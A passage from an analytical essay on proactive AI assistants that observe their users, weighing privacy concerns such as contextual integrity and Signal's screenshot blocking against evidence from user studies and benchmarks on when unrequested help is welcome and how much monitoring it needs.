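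The control objection applies much more to assistants that act than to those that only remember. An assistant that only remembers doesn't affect Ana's choices until she asks it something. Passive context-awareness is a middle course in which the assistant can show her what it has inferred and let her decide. It still has to observe her, however, and the control objection hardly applies to observation that changes nothing.

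### Information that leaves its setting

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and later in the book *Privacy in Context*, covers that gap. In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than secrecy or even a person's control over facts about themselves. Patients tell doctors things they wouldn't tell an employer, and they lose no privacy by doing so because everyone involved understands where the information may go.

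Five things describe a flow of information: whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Examples of such terms are confidentiality, a fair exchange or a legal duty to report. Changing just one of the five can break the norms of the setting.

Suppose Ana types "scan, Thursday" into a note during a call with her doctor, and a work assistant that logs keystrokes saves a memory derived from what she typed.

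| | The doctor's call | The work assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it concerns | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Her doctor | Software on her computer |
| Recipient | Ana | An assistant that helps with her work |
| Kind of information | Test results and a date | The date, perhaps with a guess about the reason |
| Terms | Medical confidence | Automatic, because she typed it |

Two weeks later, Ana asks the assistant to draft a message telling her client that the report will be late. The assistant looks for a reason, finds the scan and mentions it in the draft. A fact she learned in medical confidence is now in a draft business message, although nobody has broken into anything and she can still delete the sentence. If she is in a hurry or sharing her screen, the client may see it.

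One reply is that the recipient is Ana herself. People write medical appointments in work diaries, and nobody thinks they have violated their own privacy. This seems right for a memory that only Ana reads. It is less convincing once software uses the memory to write to other people, which a paper diary can't do.

Another reply is that norms change. Under a theory that starts from existing norms, almost any new flow of information looks suspect, including ones people would soon come to like. Nissenbaum accepts that a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old one did. A reminder of the scan could meet that standard because it helps Ana get medical care, but a mention of the scan in her memory of a client's tax affairs serves neither medicine nor accounting.

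Contextual integrity also explains why a list of forbidden data types, such as Recall's, gives limited protection. In Ana's work, a client's identity number may belong in the record, while the word "Thursday" looks harmless on its own but reveals a good deal next to the name of a clinic.

Gumbo's filter comes closer to Nissenbaum's theory because it also takes into account who the information is about and who would receive it. But it relies on the user's habits, and Ana seldom gets test results at her desk, so the filter would have little information to use.

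### Signal and the operating system

Ana can at least decide what her own assistant does with her scan. Signal's objection concerns a decision that she and the makers of her apps may not be able to make. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. But a device has to decrypt a message to display it, and an assistant built into the operating system can then read it too. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports the Signal president's conclusion that encryption no longer protects privacy if an agent processes the decrypted text on the device.

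Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, applied this argument to Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini, which can both read a phone's screen. Captured messages go to "whatever local database or remote server" the assistant is using, where Signal has no control over them. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the three main consumer operating systems, so an app developer who dislikes their terms has few alternatives. Whittaker called the change an "existential threat" to Signal.

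In May 2025, Signal blocked Recall from taking screenshots of its window on Windows 11. It has since added measures for phones. On iOS 27, a setting called Block Siri AI prevents all screenshots inside the app, and Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, notes that users don't have to turn it on. On Android, Signal blocks screenshots only after it detects an assistant trying to read the screen.

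*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, explains why Signal doesn't block all screenshots on Android. On many manufacturers' versions of the system, the app can't reliably detect a screenshot attempt, so a blocked attempt would fail with no explanation. Once Signal detects an assistant, the block stays on until the user turns it off, after which the prompt won't appear again for 90 days.

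These measures leave several gaps:

- **Macs.** Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots on macOS, and advises users to exclude the app in the system's own settings.
- **Stored files.** An assistant might retrieve messages from the device's file system without looking at the screen.
- **Agents from other companies.** Some read other apps through accessibility permissions, which exist to help people use their devices. Whittaker names Meta's agent Muse, and Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'*, mentions reports that Muse had read Signal messages.
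- **Other people's devices.** The block on Ana's phone does nothing on her client's, so each person's privacy depends partly on everyone else's settings.

A screenshot block would not stop Computer History, which logs keystrokes instead of taking screenshots. If Ana had included Signal in the applications it monitors, it could record what she typed there.

Whittaker therefore demands that operating system makers give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access, covering the screen, files, notifications and other routes, without making the app worse for its users. She also demands that they document how their assistants obtain and process data. Signal's developers had spent months investigating how they do this on iOS and Android.

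Other developers have the same difficulty. In *Can I prevent Siri from "seeing" specific parts of my app?*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks how a password manager could hide its secrets from Siri. The two tools they had found did not seem to apply.

In its 2025 post about Recall, Signal said it would have to stop supporting platforms that were no longer suitable for private apps. Carrying out that threat would hurt its own users first. Whittaker is now "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple have begun discussing the problem with Signal.

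### Users who want their screens read

Signal's default protection keeps some people from getting help they want. If a client sends Ana an address on Signal, she may reasonably want Siri to read the message and give her directions, since she owns the phone and chose to turn the assistant on. Keverenge (2026) points out in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* that the protection also stops users from taking their own screenshots. To save a picture of the client's instructions for her records, Ana would have to turn the protection off, which would expose her other conversations too.

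Ana's contacts could copy her messages long before assistants existed. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that they can take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider, and treats this as a matter of trust between people more than of technology. The comparison holds when a contact deliberately shows a message to a chatbot. It fits background observation less well, because the contact may not know that a copy exists and so can't choose to protect Ana's privacy.

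Operating system makers have begun to let users exclude apps from observation. Apple's iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, added a setting that lets users list apps that Siri AI may not read. Klosowski (2026) welcomed it in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had campaigned for such a setting. The EFF had asked for one that was easy to understand and had accepted that users would lose some features.

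Users who exclude apps do lose some features. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), also from anoni.net, reports that someone who excludes Apple's Messages can no longer have Siri AI read messages aloud or reply to them. Someone who excludes Signal can't ask Siri about anything on the Signal screen. The EFF took these losses as a sign that the setting works. The same update let Siri AI draw on more sources, including voicemails and web browsing history, so a user who excludes no apps now exposes more than before.

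Google's controls are less precise. Users can choose which apps Gemini connects to, and Signal doesn't support these connections. But Gemini can also read notifications and the screen, and users can only turn off each type of access for all apps at once. Turning off the setting that covers notifications also disables basic functions such as timers.

Apple's list gives Ana most of what she needs on her own phone, but it doesn't meet Signal's demand that developers be able to exclude their apps. Siri AI can read an app until the user excludes it. A fair objection to giving developers the final decision is that a shop or a bank could use the same opt-out to keep an assistant from comparing its prices or fees, and claim to be protecting privacy. One compromise, based on Signal's own setting, is for the developer to choose the default and the user to be able to change it. Operating systems would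 have to let Ana change it for one assistant or one conversation, which Signal's screenshot block can't do.

### If no data leaks

Suppose an assistant kept everything on Ana's own computer, its maker never saw any of it, and nobody ever broke in. Real products may not achieve this, but assuming it separates objections about security from objections about the assistant itself.

The control objection would still apply in full, because it does not depend on where the data goes. An assistant that links the wrong spreadsheet causes Ana the same trouble whether it runs on her laptop or in a data centre.

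The objection from contextual integrity would still partly apply if the data stayed on one machine. The scan could turn up in a draft to the client or on a shared screen without any security failure, particularly since Ana uses that machine for nearly everything. Nissenbaum's theory would give her little reason to object if the assistant used medical information only when she asked about her health.

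Keeping the assistant's data on the user's device would resolve only part of Signal's objection. It would remove much of the worry about exposure, since the device already had the messages. Some of that worry would remain, because Signal lets people set messages to disappear, and an assistant's summary could outlast the original message. The complaint about companies' power would not change. Whittaker makes this point about confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a server that the operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. She argues that even if it works, the companies that provide it still decide how much privacy people get. Apple has the same control over its exclusion list, which it could narrow or withdraw in a later update.

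## How much users gain

Researchers have tested most kinds of adaptation on people, mostly students and programmers, but seldom for more than a week per assistant. In several trials, people did better at a measurable task, but the same assistants often annoyed them. None of the trials covered Recall, Computer History or Siri Recap, so any estimate of what Ana would gain from those products has to rely on research prototypes.

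### Delivering messages at a better moment

The two best-known studies of timing are older than the current assistants. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke studied how interruptions affected 48 people doing an office task in a laboratory. The interrupted participants worked faster to compensate and finished sooner than the others, with no loss of quality. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort, which an evaluation that counted only finished work would have missed. Interruptions about the task were no easier on them than unrelated ones.

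In *Attention and Engagement-Awareness in the Wild* (2017), Tadashi Okoshi and colleagues changed Yahoo! JAPAN's phone app so that it held back notifications until it detected a break in the user's activity. In a three-week test with more than 680,000 users, people responded to the delayed notifications in about half the time they took with immediate ones. This suggests that the notifications arrived when people had attention to spare. It doesn't show that people worked better or felt calmer, and quick responses to news alerts benefit Yahoo more than the reader.

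Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that suggested improvements to their code, and followed them for five days of ordinary work. The programmers took up 52% of the reviews it offered just after they had committed a change, which usually means finishing a piece of work. They dismissed 62% of the offers of help it made just after they had turned down an AI edit.

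Timing may not fully explain this result. Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit has another reason to refuse more of its help, and the two offers also differed in content. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to make the same offer at both moments.

### Unrequested help with programming

Most of the controlled evidence on proactive help comes from programming, where an assistant can read the whole document and automated tests can check the result. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made suggestions without being asked. The tasks included adding features to an online store and working with an unfamiliar software package.

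| Assistant | Minimum wait before suggesting | Suggestions at a time | Increase in percentage of tests passed | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18.0% | 90% |
| Standard, with a preview of each edit | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions of the assistant improved the students' code by a statistically significant amount. Their test results differed little compared with the margins of error, so the preview probably did no harm. Preferences differed much more clearly. Students using the persistent assistant passed about as many extra tests as those with previews, but fewer than half preferred it, and they often called it distracting or annoying. A company that measured only output would have had little reason to make the assistant appear less often.

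The comparison gave the new assistants an important advantage because the ordinary chatbot had no access to the students' code. One student called it "pretty useless because it didn't have any of the context". The improvement therefore combines the benefits of reading the code and offering help unasked. Ana could get the first benefit alone by sharing her document with a chatbot that answers only when she asks.

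Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, came closer to separating the two. They gave 18 computer science students three programming tasks, allowing up to 30 minutes for each and providing a different version of an assistant each time. All three versions used the same language model and basic instructions, but one responded only to requests. The other two could also send messages and edit the code without being asked, and one of these showed the AI's position and activity with a moving cursor.

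Students took about 17 minutes per task on average, with no significant difference between versions of the assistant. They completed 50 of the 54 tasks, so the assistants had little room to improve the success rate. Students did spend less time making sense of each response from the proactive versions, about 19 or 20 seconds compared with 35 seconds for the version that waited for requests. Kuo and colleagues found a similar gap, with 45 seconds for unrequested help and 101 seconds for requested help. However, the programmers in that study chose what to ask about, and may have asked about harder problems than the assistant raised.

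Students in Pu and colleagues' study didn't finish faster despite the seconds they saved, perhaps because the interruptions took up that time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 1.6 with the assistant that waited, 4.6 with the basic proactive version and 3.8 with the proactive version that showed a cursor. The difference between the two proactive versions could have been due to chance.

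Of the 398 times the assistants acted unasked, students engaged with the result 212 times, ignored or missed it 138 times, and found it disruptive 48 times. Whether students engaged depended heavily on what had prompted the offer. They engaged with about two thirds of the offers made when they ran the program. They ignored about half of those made when they finished a block of code, because many of these offers just acknowledged the work and asked if they needed anything else. The assistants also treated comments in the code as instructions, when some students had written them as notes to themselves.

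Lumière treated a pause as a sign that someone might need help. Students in Pu and colleagues' study said that when they stopped typing for a long time, they were usually thinking, and that they would rather try to solve the problem themselves before asking for help. The researchers had expected pauses to be moments of low mental effort, but found roughly the opposite.

Chen and colleagues found some support for the claim that assistants can give help people wouldn't think to request. On system-building tasks, 33% of students wrote their own tests when they had a proactive assistant, compared with 13% when they had the chatbot. All students had been instructed to write tests. One student said the assistant "suggested things I didn't consider and didn't know to ask for", including spelling corrections. This is better evidence than Gumbo's anecdotes, although the chatbot's inability to see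 the code affects this comparison too.

Users can finish more work but understand less of it. Half of the students in Pu and colleagues' study came to rely on the AI to write code while they reviewed it, and some worried about maintaining code they no longer fully understood. Neither study tested how well students could explain or fix their work afterwards. That ability would matter to Ana if the tax authority questioned a figure six months later.

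### Keeping people to a stated goal

An assistant can also infer what people are doing to help them stick to what they have decided to do. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, tested software that asks users for a goal at the start of a session, such as studying for a course, then asks a couple of questions to clarify it. Every two seconds, a language model compares the goal with a screenshot, the name of the application and any web address. If the user leaves the task for more than four seconds, the software shows a small message suggesting they return to it, and repeats the message every 30 seconds until they do.

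The researchers ran a three-week trial with 22 students and job seekers, who used each of three applications for a week in random order. One application only recorded activity. Another asked for a goal and showed a reminder of it every 25 minutes, whatever the user was doing. The third was the full assistant.

The language model estimated that participants spent 10.4% of their time off task with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder. They used the applications for an average of 2.9 hours a day, so the difference is roughly ten minutes a day. This estimate is weak evidence of the assistant's success because it uses the same scoring method that the assistant uses to decide when to intervene. Participants' own ratings of how well they had kept to their goals also improved, from 4.23 to 4.44 out of 5. But the two measures correlated at only −0.2, where −1 would mean perfect agreement.

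Weekly ratings of concentration averaged 2.90 out of 5 with recording alone, 3.34 with the simple reminder and 3.74 with the assistant. Slightly more than half of the improvement therefore came from writing down a goal and seeing it again, which requires no monitoring. The remaining 0.40 may have come from the screen reading, but its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.88.

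Participants also found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative. Even so, 64% said in interviews that they would use it if it were released, compared with 50% for the simple reminder. They may have been more willing to accept interruptions because they had chosen the goal themselves. Ana might tolerate being told that she has stopped working on her report because she asked for such messages, but resent an equally accurate suggestion that she hadn't asked for.

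### Help through smart glasses

The main benefit of wearable assistants so far is that users have less to explain. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected camera glasses to an AI agent that could send email, browse the web and control devices. A wearer could look at a book and ask the agent to check its reviews and add it to a shopping cart.

Twelve people tried the system in laboratory sessions of about 90 minutes. For comparison, they also used the glasses with an AI that could see but not act, and a phone agent that could act but not see. With the combined system, they completed tasks 13% to 37% faster and rated them 7% to 46% less difficult. The time savings were statistically clear only for writing an email and controlling a lamp, and only compared with the glasses that couldn't act. The trial therefore didn't establish that people were faster when the agent could see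 continuously than when they described things to it on a phone.

Participants completed fewer tasks successfully with the combined system (85%) than with the phone agent (90%) or the glasses alone (98%), though these differences could have been due to chance. The combined system succeeded only 58% of the time at making a note from a printed receipt, mainly because it misread small print.

Four of the researchers then wore the glasses in daily life for about 14 days each on average. They made 555 requests, 39% of which used the camera. One wearer realised partway through a conversation that it was worth keeping and asked the system to save it, which was possible only because the microphone had already been on. Another asked about a printed page that had moved out of view, and the system used an earlier image. These are advantages of continuous monitoring over observation on request. But the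 wearers started every interaction by voice, so the trial provides no evidence about help they hadn't asked for.

### How often an offer is wanted

People don't need help at most moments in a working day, which makes good timing harder than an assistant's test scores may suggest. Suppose an assistant considers 200 moments in Ana's day, and she would welcome help at 10 of them. It detects 80% of those 10 and wrongly offers help at 10% of the other 190, so 19 of its 27 offers are unwelcome.

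| | Ana wants help | Ana does not want help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant offers help | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Assistant holds back | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Recall is the share of wanted interventions that the assistant makes, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its interventions that Ana wants, here 8 out of 27, or 30%. The assistant makes the right decision at 179 of the 200 moments, but software that never intervened would be right at 190, because Ana wants help at only 10. For this reason, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends reporting how often people need help before any other figure, along with the number of unwanted interventions per hour. Ana would get 19 unwanted interventions in an eight-hour day, or more than two an hour.

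If each wanted offer is worth 4 units and each false alarm does 6 units of harm, as assumed earlier for a panel beside Ana's report, the eight wanted offers would be worth 32 units and the 19 false alarms would do 114 units of harm. Ana would be better off turning the assistant off. To make it worth using at the same recall, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to below 3% or make each unwanted offer much less annoying.

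*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge such moments, using recordings of real work. Volunteers, mostly students, let software capture their screens once a second for more than 500 hours in total. The researchers divided the recordings into about 28,000 events, each a stretch of activity in one application. The volunteers were using an AI chatbot in about a quarter of these events.

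The benchmark counts users as needing help at the moments when they turned to a chatbot. A model receives the preceding five minutes of activity and has to predict whether the user needs help now and, if so, what kind of help and roughly what they will ask. For comparison, the researchers chose moments when the user was doing something similar but didn't turn to a chatbot, so a model couldn't score well just by detecting that someone had left the computer.

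The most accurate model tested without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right about when to offer help 64.4% of the time, with a precision of 60.8% and a recall of 81.1%. The published scores imply that users needed help in about half of the test cases, so a program that always offered help would be right about half the time and have an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.67. The highest F1 among models without extra training was 0.71. Training a small Llama model on 741 examples of real activity raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%. Even then, it identified the kind of help the person wanted only 42% of the time.

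DeepSeek's precision would be much lower in ordinary use. Judging by its scores, it offered help at about 52% of the moments when the user didn't need it. At that rate it would make 99 unwanted offers during Ana's day and about eight wanted ones, for a precision of under 8%. The real figure should be higher, because the researchers chose difficult cases and much of Ana's day would be easier to judge. But its 60.8% precision on a balanced test doesn't mean she would want six in ten of its offers.

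The benchmark's definition of need also leaves out help that people don't know to ask for, so it would count an offer to link Ana's two documents as a mistake.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and the other models in that test are now old, but newer ones have trouble with timing too. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), which tests assistants on video from wearable cameras, models detected up to 79.5% of the moments when they should notify the user, but their precision was mostly below 10% and the best F1 was 0.19. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) found the opposite problem in models trained specifically to be proactive, which often stayed silent when they should have responded.

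Further training can help with both problems. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), training a separate model to decide when to intervene raised F1 by about 12 points when the system knew what kind of assistance to give. The gain was under 5 points when the system knew only its general role, which is closer to what Ana's assistant would know. Learning from one person's reactions also looks promising. Shao and colleagues report that Coco's F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 in a week-long trial with ten people.

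Developers can also avoid much of the problem by offering help only after events that are easy to detect. Kuo and colleagues' assistant offered help at three such points, about three times per programmer per day. It could detect a commit with certainty, so it didn't have to guess whether the programmer was busy. Ana's accounting software could wait until she marks a return as ready for review. She would miss the offer to link her documents while she was copying figures, but she would avoid most of the 19 false alarms.

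### When the novelty wears off

People may rate a new assistant highly because it is new, or because they want to please the researchers who built it. The students in Chen and colleagues' study had only 20 minutes with their assistant, which is too short to show whether they would keep it on. Choi and colleagues' participants had a week, but they knew that one of the three applications contained an AI assistant.

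The programmers in Kuo and colleagues' study gave the assistant a respectable usability score of 72.8 out of 100, but they had used it for only five days. Whether people keep using an assistant without being asked would be a better test of its value than a questionnaire, but none of these three studies was long enough to show that.

Some assistants may become more useful over time. The four researchers who wore the VisionClaw glasses began with simple questions about news and weather. As the system stored more of their conversations, they moved on to requests that drew on those conversations, their calendars and their email. An assistant that remembers may therefore look least useful in short trials. But these four had built the system, so they were unusually likely to keep using it.

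### Who gains most

Chen and colleagues found that students' gains did not differ significantly with their knowledge of the programming language or how often they used AI tools. Inexperienced users should gain more than experts if proactive help mainly benefits people who don't know when to ask. But the study had only 65 students divided among three assistants, and only 9% called themselves beginners, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between beginners and experts. Women gained significantly more than men, for reasons the study doesn't establish.

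Choi and colleagues accepted only people who reported at least moderate trouble with digital distraction. Their results may therefore overstate how much the assistant would help someone like Ana if she already concentrates well, since she would lose less time to distraction and could still receive mistaken reminders.

People with memory difficulties could gain much more. Notebooks and reminder apps require someone to notice that a detail matters and write it down while a conversation continues. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) point out in *REMORA* that memory impairment affects the noticing most directly. Their assistant records speech with consent, extracts details such as appointments and where people put things, and answers questions about them later.

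Ten people who reported memory difficulties tried the assistant in short scripted scenarios. Direct questions usually retrieved the right detail, and participants found short answers easier to use than long ones. The researchers didn't report a success rate or compare the assistant with a notebook or a relative, and the sessions were supervised. They cite stronger evidence for SenseCam, an older wearable camera. Looking through its pictures afterwards helped people with memory impairment recall events.

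Mistakes would also harm these users more. REMORA's speech recognition got 5.7% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud, and 10.0% when the researchers added a slight echo like an ordinary room's. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones, so the transcript still read fluently. Someone who has forgotten what dose a doctor prescribed can't tell that the assistant has stored a different number.

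A feature such as Live Rewind could plausibly help people with hearing difficulties by letting them read a sentence they had missed without asking the speaker to repeat it. But none of these trials reports results for people with hearing loss, and these users would often need the feature in noisy places, where speech recognition makes more mistakes. When Jawaid and colleagues added loud background noise to the clear recordings, the error rate rose from 5.7% to 10.6%.

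## How much monitoring the gains require

Most of the assistants in these trials observed people continuously while running, so the results don't show whether less observation would have been enough. The amount needed seems to depend on the kind of help. Software can often detect from a few crude signals that someone shouldn't be interrupted, but to suggest a link between two documents, it has to infer something about what the person is working on. The most detailed recent study of that second kind of help compared ways of learning from observation but didn't test how much observation the assistant needed.

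### Capture, inference and retention

"Continuous monitoring" can refer to three activities that don't have to happen together: capturing raw data all day, inferring all day what the user is doing, and retaining what the software learns.

Apple's Live Rewind does little more than capture, since it holds recent sound but transcribes it only when the wearer presses the button. Inference can also run without new capture. A phone with access to Ana's calendar could use entries she typed weeks ago to estimate all day whether she is in a meeting, and discard each estimate when the meeting ends. If Ana shares one spreadsheet with an Appshot and asks the assistant to remember it, the assistant might keep that memory for years, even though it observed only one window, once.

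An improvement in one of the three may leave the others unchanged. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to decide whether an offer of help is worth considering, to avoid running a much larger one when the right response is to do nothing. On a benchmark of phone use, the rate of unwanted offers fell from 13.8% to 7.2%, and the expected amount of computation fell by 69%. The researchers also retrained the large model, so the small one may not account for all of the improvement in accuracy. But the small model still received the screenshots, the user's profile and the state of the phone. The design reduces inference but not capture, so it would save Ana's battery without collecting less data about her.

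### From one window to an open microphone

The table orders the main ways of observing roughly from least to most intrusive.

| The assistant observes | Example | What it could collect from Ana's morning |
|---|---|---|
| On request | An Appshot | The one window she shares |
| On a trigger | A check when she marks a return as ready for review | The return at that moment |
| On a schedule | A look at the front window once an hour | A few moments, whatever she is doing then |
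| Input events | Computer History | What she types, clicks and opens in the applications she has included |
| Periodic screenshots | Recall | Most of what appears on her screen, including what clients write to her |
| Constant audio or video | Camera glasses with an open microphone | What she looks at and what people say near her |

The order depends on how each method is implemented. Taking a screenshot every second is effectively continuous capture. An open microphone can reveal less than a single screenshot if the software keeps only the times when someone was speaking. Triggers are unintrusive only when detecting them requires no extra observation. Ana's accounting program already records when she changes the status of a return, but an assistant that waits for her to "look stuck" has to observe her all morning.

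Less intrusive options also miss more chances to help. A check at the end of the return would come too late to save Ana from copying the figures by hand.

### Screenshots and input events

OpenAI has tried two of these options for much the same purpose. According to OpenAI, Chronicle captured the screen, and a temporary Codex session then processed selected images, text extracted from them, timings and file locations. Its replacement, Computer History, records interaction events instead. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* notes that OpenAI calls it a rebuilt system rather than a renamed Chronicle.

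A screenshot of Ana's inbox includes every visible message, whether or not she opens it. A log of her input should leave out most of the messages she ignores, but it can include a sentence she typed and deleted between two screenshots.

Input events can also include more than clicks and keystrokes. The memory file that MacStories examined mentioned a button labelled "Upload 1" on a web page. The software presumably got the label from the accessibility framework, which supplies such labels to screen readers. A client's name could therefore enter Ana's memory files without her typing it.

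The reviewer received concise, correct answers about the day's work and about a conversation with a colleague. Input events are therefore enough for at least some of what people want from a memory, although the reviewer had used the feature for only a few hours. OpenAI's documentation doesn't compare the answers from the two features. Privacy may not have been the only reason for the change, since OpenAI had warned that Chronicle quickly used up subscribers' allowances for running its models. The switch is good evidence that OpenAI, which had every reason to want a useful memory, thought it could do without pictures, but it is not evidence that pictures add nothing.

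Researchers have also built assistants that work without screen images. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone and 143 tasks, with one language model playing the user and another the assistant. The assistant receives a record of the user's actions, such as opening the messaging app and searching for a conversation. In the paper's example, the user has a half-finished shopping list and a text from a roommate saying they are out of soap, and the assistant adds soap to the list without being asked.

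This assistant may have at least as much information as one that captures the screen. It can read data in all the apps and receives the full text of each notification, while the simulated user gets only a shortened version. On Ana's phone, such an assistant could read an email from the clinic before she opened it. Not capturing the screen protects her only if the assistant doesn't get the same information in another way.

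### What a few sensors can detect

The best evidence that an assistant can manage with little information comes from research on interruptions. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment with four university administrators. The researchers recorded 602 hours of audio and video in the administrators' offices and asked them about twice an hour to rate how interruptible they were on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "highly non-interruptible". About 32% of the ratings were 5, so software that always predicted a lower rating would have been right about 68% of the time.

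To learn which sensors would be worth building without having to build them all, the researchers had people go through the recordings and note what each sensor would have detected, such as a guest in the room or a hand on the mouse. They then trained models on these notes to pick out the highly non-interruptible moments. For comparison, 40 people watched short clips and made the same judgment.

| Basis for the judgment | Accuracy |
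|---|---|
| Always assuming the person is not highly non-interruptible | 68.0% |
| Whether anyone in the office is talking | 75.9% |
| People watching and listening to the clips | 76.9% |
| Talking, telephone, keyboard, mouse and time of day | 79.2% |
| Best model using the full set of simulated sensors | 82.4% |

A single yes-or-no signal, whether someone was talking, identified unwelcome interruptions about as well as people who had pictures and sound. Talking was informative because many situations in which an interruption is unwelcome involve it, including phone calls and visits.

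A follow-up with real sensors appeared in 2004, before the longer article. In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Hudson and Lai studied ten people at a corporate research laboratory. Their software used a microphone to detect talking but logged only when sounds began and ended. Even without the microphone, models for the three groups of workers were right 79% to 82% of the time, compared with 68% to 74% for always assuming that a person could be interrupted.

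These accuracy figures understate how much the microphone mattered for the two managers. Removing it lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 81.6%, but it also cut the number of highly non-interruptible moments the model detected from 51 of 63 to 28. An assistant relying on the model without the microphone would have interrupted the managers at more than half of those moments. The managers spent much of their time in conversation, so a small amount of information about sound made a large difference.

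Some of the other signals were also more intrusive than motion detection. The software logged the title of every open window, and on Ana's computer those titles would include clients' names.

Still, neither study needed the contents of a document or the words of a conversation. An assistant needs more information to choose what to offer than to know when not to interrupt. It could hold back Ana's newsletter during the client call just by detecting the call, but the sensors couldn't detect that she had copied the same figures four times, or that one of the held messages was urgent.

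### How Coco observes and learns

Coco, the desktop assistant that Shao and colleagues built, collects much more. It observes the screen throughout the day and uses people's reactions to learn when each of them wants help.

The software groups screenshots and the accompanying mouse and keyboard actions into short periods, and drops nearly identical screenshots. A language model called the observer then receives the remaining screenshots and some of what Coco has stored about earlier activity. It writes a short description of what has happened, a guess at the user's immediate goal and a reason for or against offering help, and then answers yes or no on whether to offer it. In a test on a 30-minute recording, the observer made 80 such judgments. At that rate, it would make 1,280 in an eight-hour day.

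If the answer is yes, another model prepares the help. A small pop-up describes it in a few words beside a button labelled "Help me with this", and the user sees the rest only after clicking.

Coco keeps the observer's descriptions in memory. From time to time, it uses the General User Model method to derive broader claims from them. It links each claim to the descriptions that support it. For the next judgment, the observer receives the most recent descriptions and the claims most relevant to them. After Ana's third tax return of the week, the memory might include a claim that she copies figures from her spreadsheets by hand.

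Coco treats a click on the button as a sign that the offer was right and a rejection as a sign that it was wrong. With only these signals, Coco could avoid rejections by making fewer offers, and it would then get less feedback to correct this. The model therefore later searches its records for times when it made no offer and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned to an AI tool. It looks for an earlier moment when it could have detected the need and marks that moment as a missed opportunity.

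The model then rewrites its mistaken judgments and learns from the corrected versions, either by adjusting a small set of extra weights or by revising a list of up to 50 written rules in the observer's instructions. One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined the rules it developed. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as an opportunity to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in the "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it distinguished writing new material, which the researcher welcomed help with, from adding facts they had already checked, which they preferred to do alone.

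An assistant also has to retain data in order to learn. Coco can learn from Ana's reactions by keeping records only of the moments when it made an offer, but to find the offers it should have made, it also needs a record of what she was doing the rest of the time.

### Telling an assistant what you want

Shao and colleagues tested Coco on a simulated benchmark before giving it to real users. They took recordings of 108 computer tasks and wrote descriptions of four imaginary users with different attitudes to help. One wanted to hand over repetitive work, and another preferred guidance when stuck. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, read each description and judged whether that user would want help at particular moments. The researchers kept a judgment only if the model repeated it twice, and people reviewed the judgments that a user would want help.

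On average across the four imaginary users, an observer with 9 billion parameters scored an F1 of 0.186 without training. Its F1 rose to 0.393 with the description of the user's preferences, and to 0.483 when it instead adapted to each user by revising its written rules. The description alone therefore gave about 70% of the improvement that adapting did. A profile that a model inferred from the user's training data was much less useful, raising F1 only to 0.209.

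These figures are evidence against the claim that an assistant must learn people's preferences by observing them. But they probably overstate how much Ana could gain by writing down her preferences, because Kimi used the same descriptions to decide what each imaginary user wanted, and a real person's wishes would never follow a short description so closely. The comparison also makes adaptation look more effective than it would be in practice. Coco could learn from more than 500 labelled moments for each imaginary user, including moments when it had made no offer, while a real user would supply only occasional clicks and requests.

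Adaptation also increased false alarms. The untrained observer offered help at 4.7% of the moments when the user didn't want any. That rate was 16.0% with the description and 24.9% after adaptation. Recall, the share of moments when the user wanted help and the assistant offered it, rose less, from 43% with the description to 49% after adaptation.

The averages also hide large differences between the imaginary users. The last column of the table shows what a program would score by offering help every time, calculated from the number of moments in the test when the user wanted help.

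| Imaginary user | Moments when help was wanted | F1 untrained | F1 with description | F1 after adaptation | F1 if always offering help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
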